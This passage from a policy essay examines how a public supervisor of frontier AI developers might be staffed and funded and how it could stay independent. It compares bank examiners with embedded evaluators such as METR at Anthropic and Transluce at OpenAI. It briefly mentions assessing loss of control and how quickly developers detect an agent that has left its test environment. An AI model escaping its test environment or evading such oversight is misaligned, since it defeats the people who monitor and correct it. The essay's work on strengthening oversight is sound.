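A supervisor staffed for its average workload would have too few reviewers in busy months. In the starting estimate, an average of about 2.8 reviews are under way at a time, which three teams of eight could handle. But if releases came at random times and each review began immediately, more than three reviews would be under way 30% of the time. To reduce the overload to about 6% of the time, the supervisor would need five teams, or 47 reviewers allowing for holidays and training.

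Releases probably cluster, because developers respond to each other. If all six developers released a model in the same fortnight, the supervisor would need 48 reviewers working at once and about 57 on its payroll. With only three teams, three of the developers would wait six weeks for their reviews to begin.

Deadlines also increase the number of staff needed. The voluntary American reviews last 30 days, so completing 48 person-weeks of work in that time takes about 11 people instead of eight. Adding people can't speed up some work, such as a trial in which volunteers attempt a laboratory task, because the trial lasts as long as the task does.

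A supervisor could keep reserve staff for busy periods, but legislators may see idle experts as waste. It could also borrow staff from other agencies or hire consultants, as the ECB did. The cheapest option may be to start reviews while models are still in training, which would require developers to give notice several months before release.

### What it would cost and who would pay

If each employee costs $400,000 a year, including pay, computing and a secure office, an organisation of 50 would cost $20 million a year. One with 61 reviewers and as many support staff would cost about $49 million. Higher computing costs could raise both figures considerably.

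Two comparisons suggest that the lower figure is at least the right order of magnitude. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. The ECB paid about €400,000 for outside support on each model investigation. At that rate, 24 reviews would cost €9.6 million, excluding supervisors' salaries.

Developers could easily afford the $49 million. Split equally among six companies, it is about $8 million each, which is 1.6% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer in California and a negligible share for the biggest. On the same assumptions, the $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024 would pay for only 25 people.

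Fees set by law would also protect the supervisor from budget cuts by the legislature after an unpopular decision. They wouldn't protect it from other political pressure, such as from a president who can dismiss the agency's head or leave the post empty.

### Outside evaluators

Developers have begun to let outside organisations do some of this work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, desks and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this employee-like access and says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR publishes its own results and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

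Anthropic can still remove a good deal from what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to the paper it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, so the public knows how much of the argument is missing but has to take that part on trust.

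OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) as assessors. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

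Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning and examine selected internal tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

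| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | The supervisor, often from compulsory fees |
| Who chooses them | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person | The supervisor |
| Who decides what they see | Anthropic, which has granted employee-like access | OpenAI | The supervisor, under its legal powers |
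| Who can hold back findings from the public | Anthropic, by redaction | OpenAI, by requesting redactions and barring results on internal models | The supervisor |
| What happens if the firm ignores a finding | They can say so in public, within the redaction rules | They can say so in public and go to the board's committee | The supervisor can order changes |

Outside AI evaluators such as METR and Transluce exist largely to publish their findings, which gives them one advantage over bank examiners. American bank examination reports are confidential, so the public usually learns of a bank's faults only if the supervisor takes formal action. A law could combine the two approaches by letting a regulator's examiners see everything and requiring the regulator to publish a summary.

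Talking to employees shows one limit of the private arrangements. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but finds the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

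Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. The point about authority is hard to dispute, because Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR lists 27 technical employees, almost exactly the number in the starting estimate, but it also does its own research and has agreed to work at OpenAI. It could not review every frontier release even if every developer invited it.

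METR's work is useful despite this criticism, because without METR nobody outside Anthropic would have examined the speed of the company's research in such detail. An evaluator that can publish an embarrassing finding has some influence over a company that cares about its reputation. It has the least influence over companies that don't care about their reputation or that never invite an evaluator in.

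### When supervisors come to depend on the firms

A supervisor with full legal powers can still adopt a company's view of itself, as the OCC's examiners did when they accepted JPMorgan's reassurances in 2012. Examiners need the firm's staff to explain the data, spend more time with them than with their own colleagues, and may hope to work for the firm later.

In AI, evaluators and the companies they assess already know each other well. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. METR refuses payment from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A government supervisor would recruit from the same small group of people. It might also have to learn from the same evaluators,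 since the EU AI Office already pays METR for help with methods of assessing loss of control.

Moving examiners to another firm every few years makes them less likely to become attached to one, but the team loses what they have learned. If the six members of a team each stay two years, three newcomers a year have to learn how the developer trains its models, and its methods may change before they finish. Letting some members stay longer would lose less knowledge. The ECB also has people from another country check each inspection report, which gives a fresh view without moving the inspectors.

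Restrictions on later jobs are harder to apply. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they examined. The same rule for AI examiners would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also deter applicants, who may expect to change employers often. The supervisor could pay people during the waiting period, but it would need a larger budget.

Fees protect a supervisor's independence only if firms can't choose which supervisor they pay. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it from the OCC to another federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a financial reason to be accommodating. The same danger would exist if AI developers could choose among competing private verifiers. The danger is smaller with a single public supervisor,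 although one that gets half its income from one developer might still hesitate to put that developer out of business.

Comparing firms gives the supervisor knowledge that no single firm has. If five developers can detect within minutes that an agent has left its test environment and a sixth needs days, an examiner doesn't have to accept the sixth's claim that faster detection is impossible. The comparison won't reveal a weakness that all six share, and it requires the same measurements at every company, which a supervisor can demand but an invited evaluator can only request.

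Publishing decisions lets others check whether the supervisor has become too lenient. The supervisor could be required to publish its reasons for each approval, refusal or order, with the test results next to the official limit, and to release the redacted evidence after two years unless that would still help an attacker. Most commercial secrets about a model would be worthless by then. After an incident, outsiders could compare what happened with what the examiners had known, and a supervisor that had repeatedly accepted a company's assurances would have to explain why.
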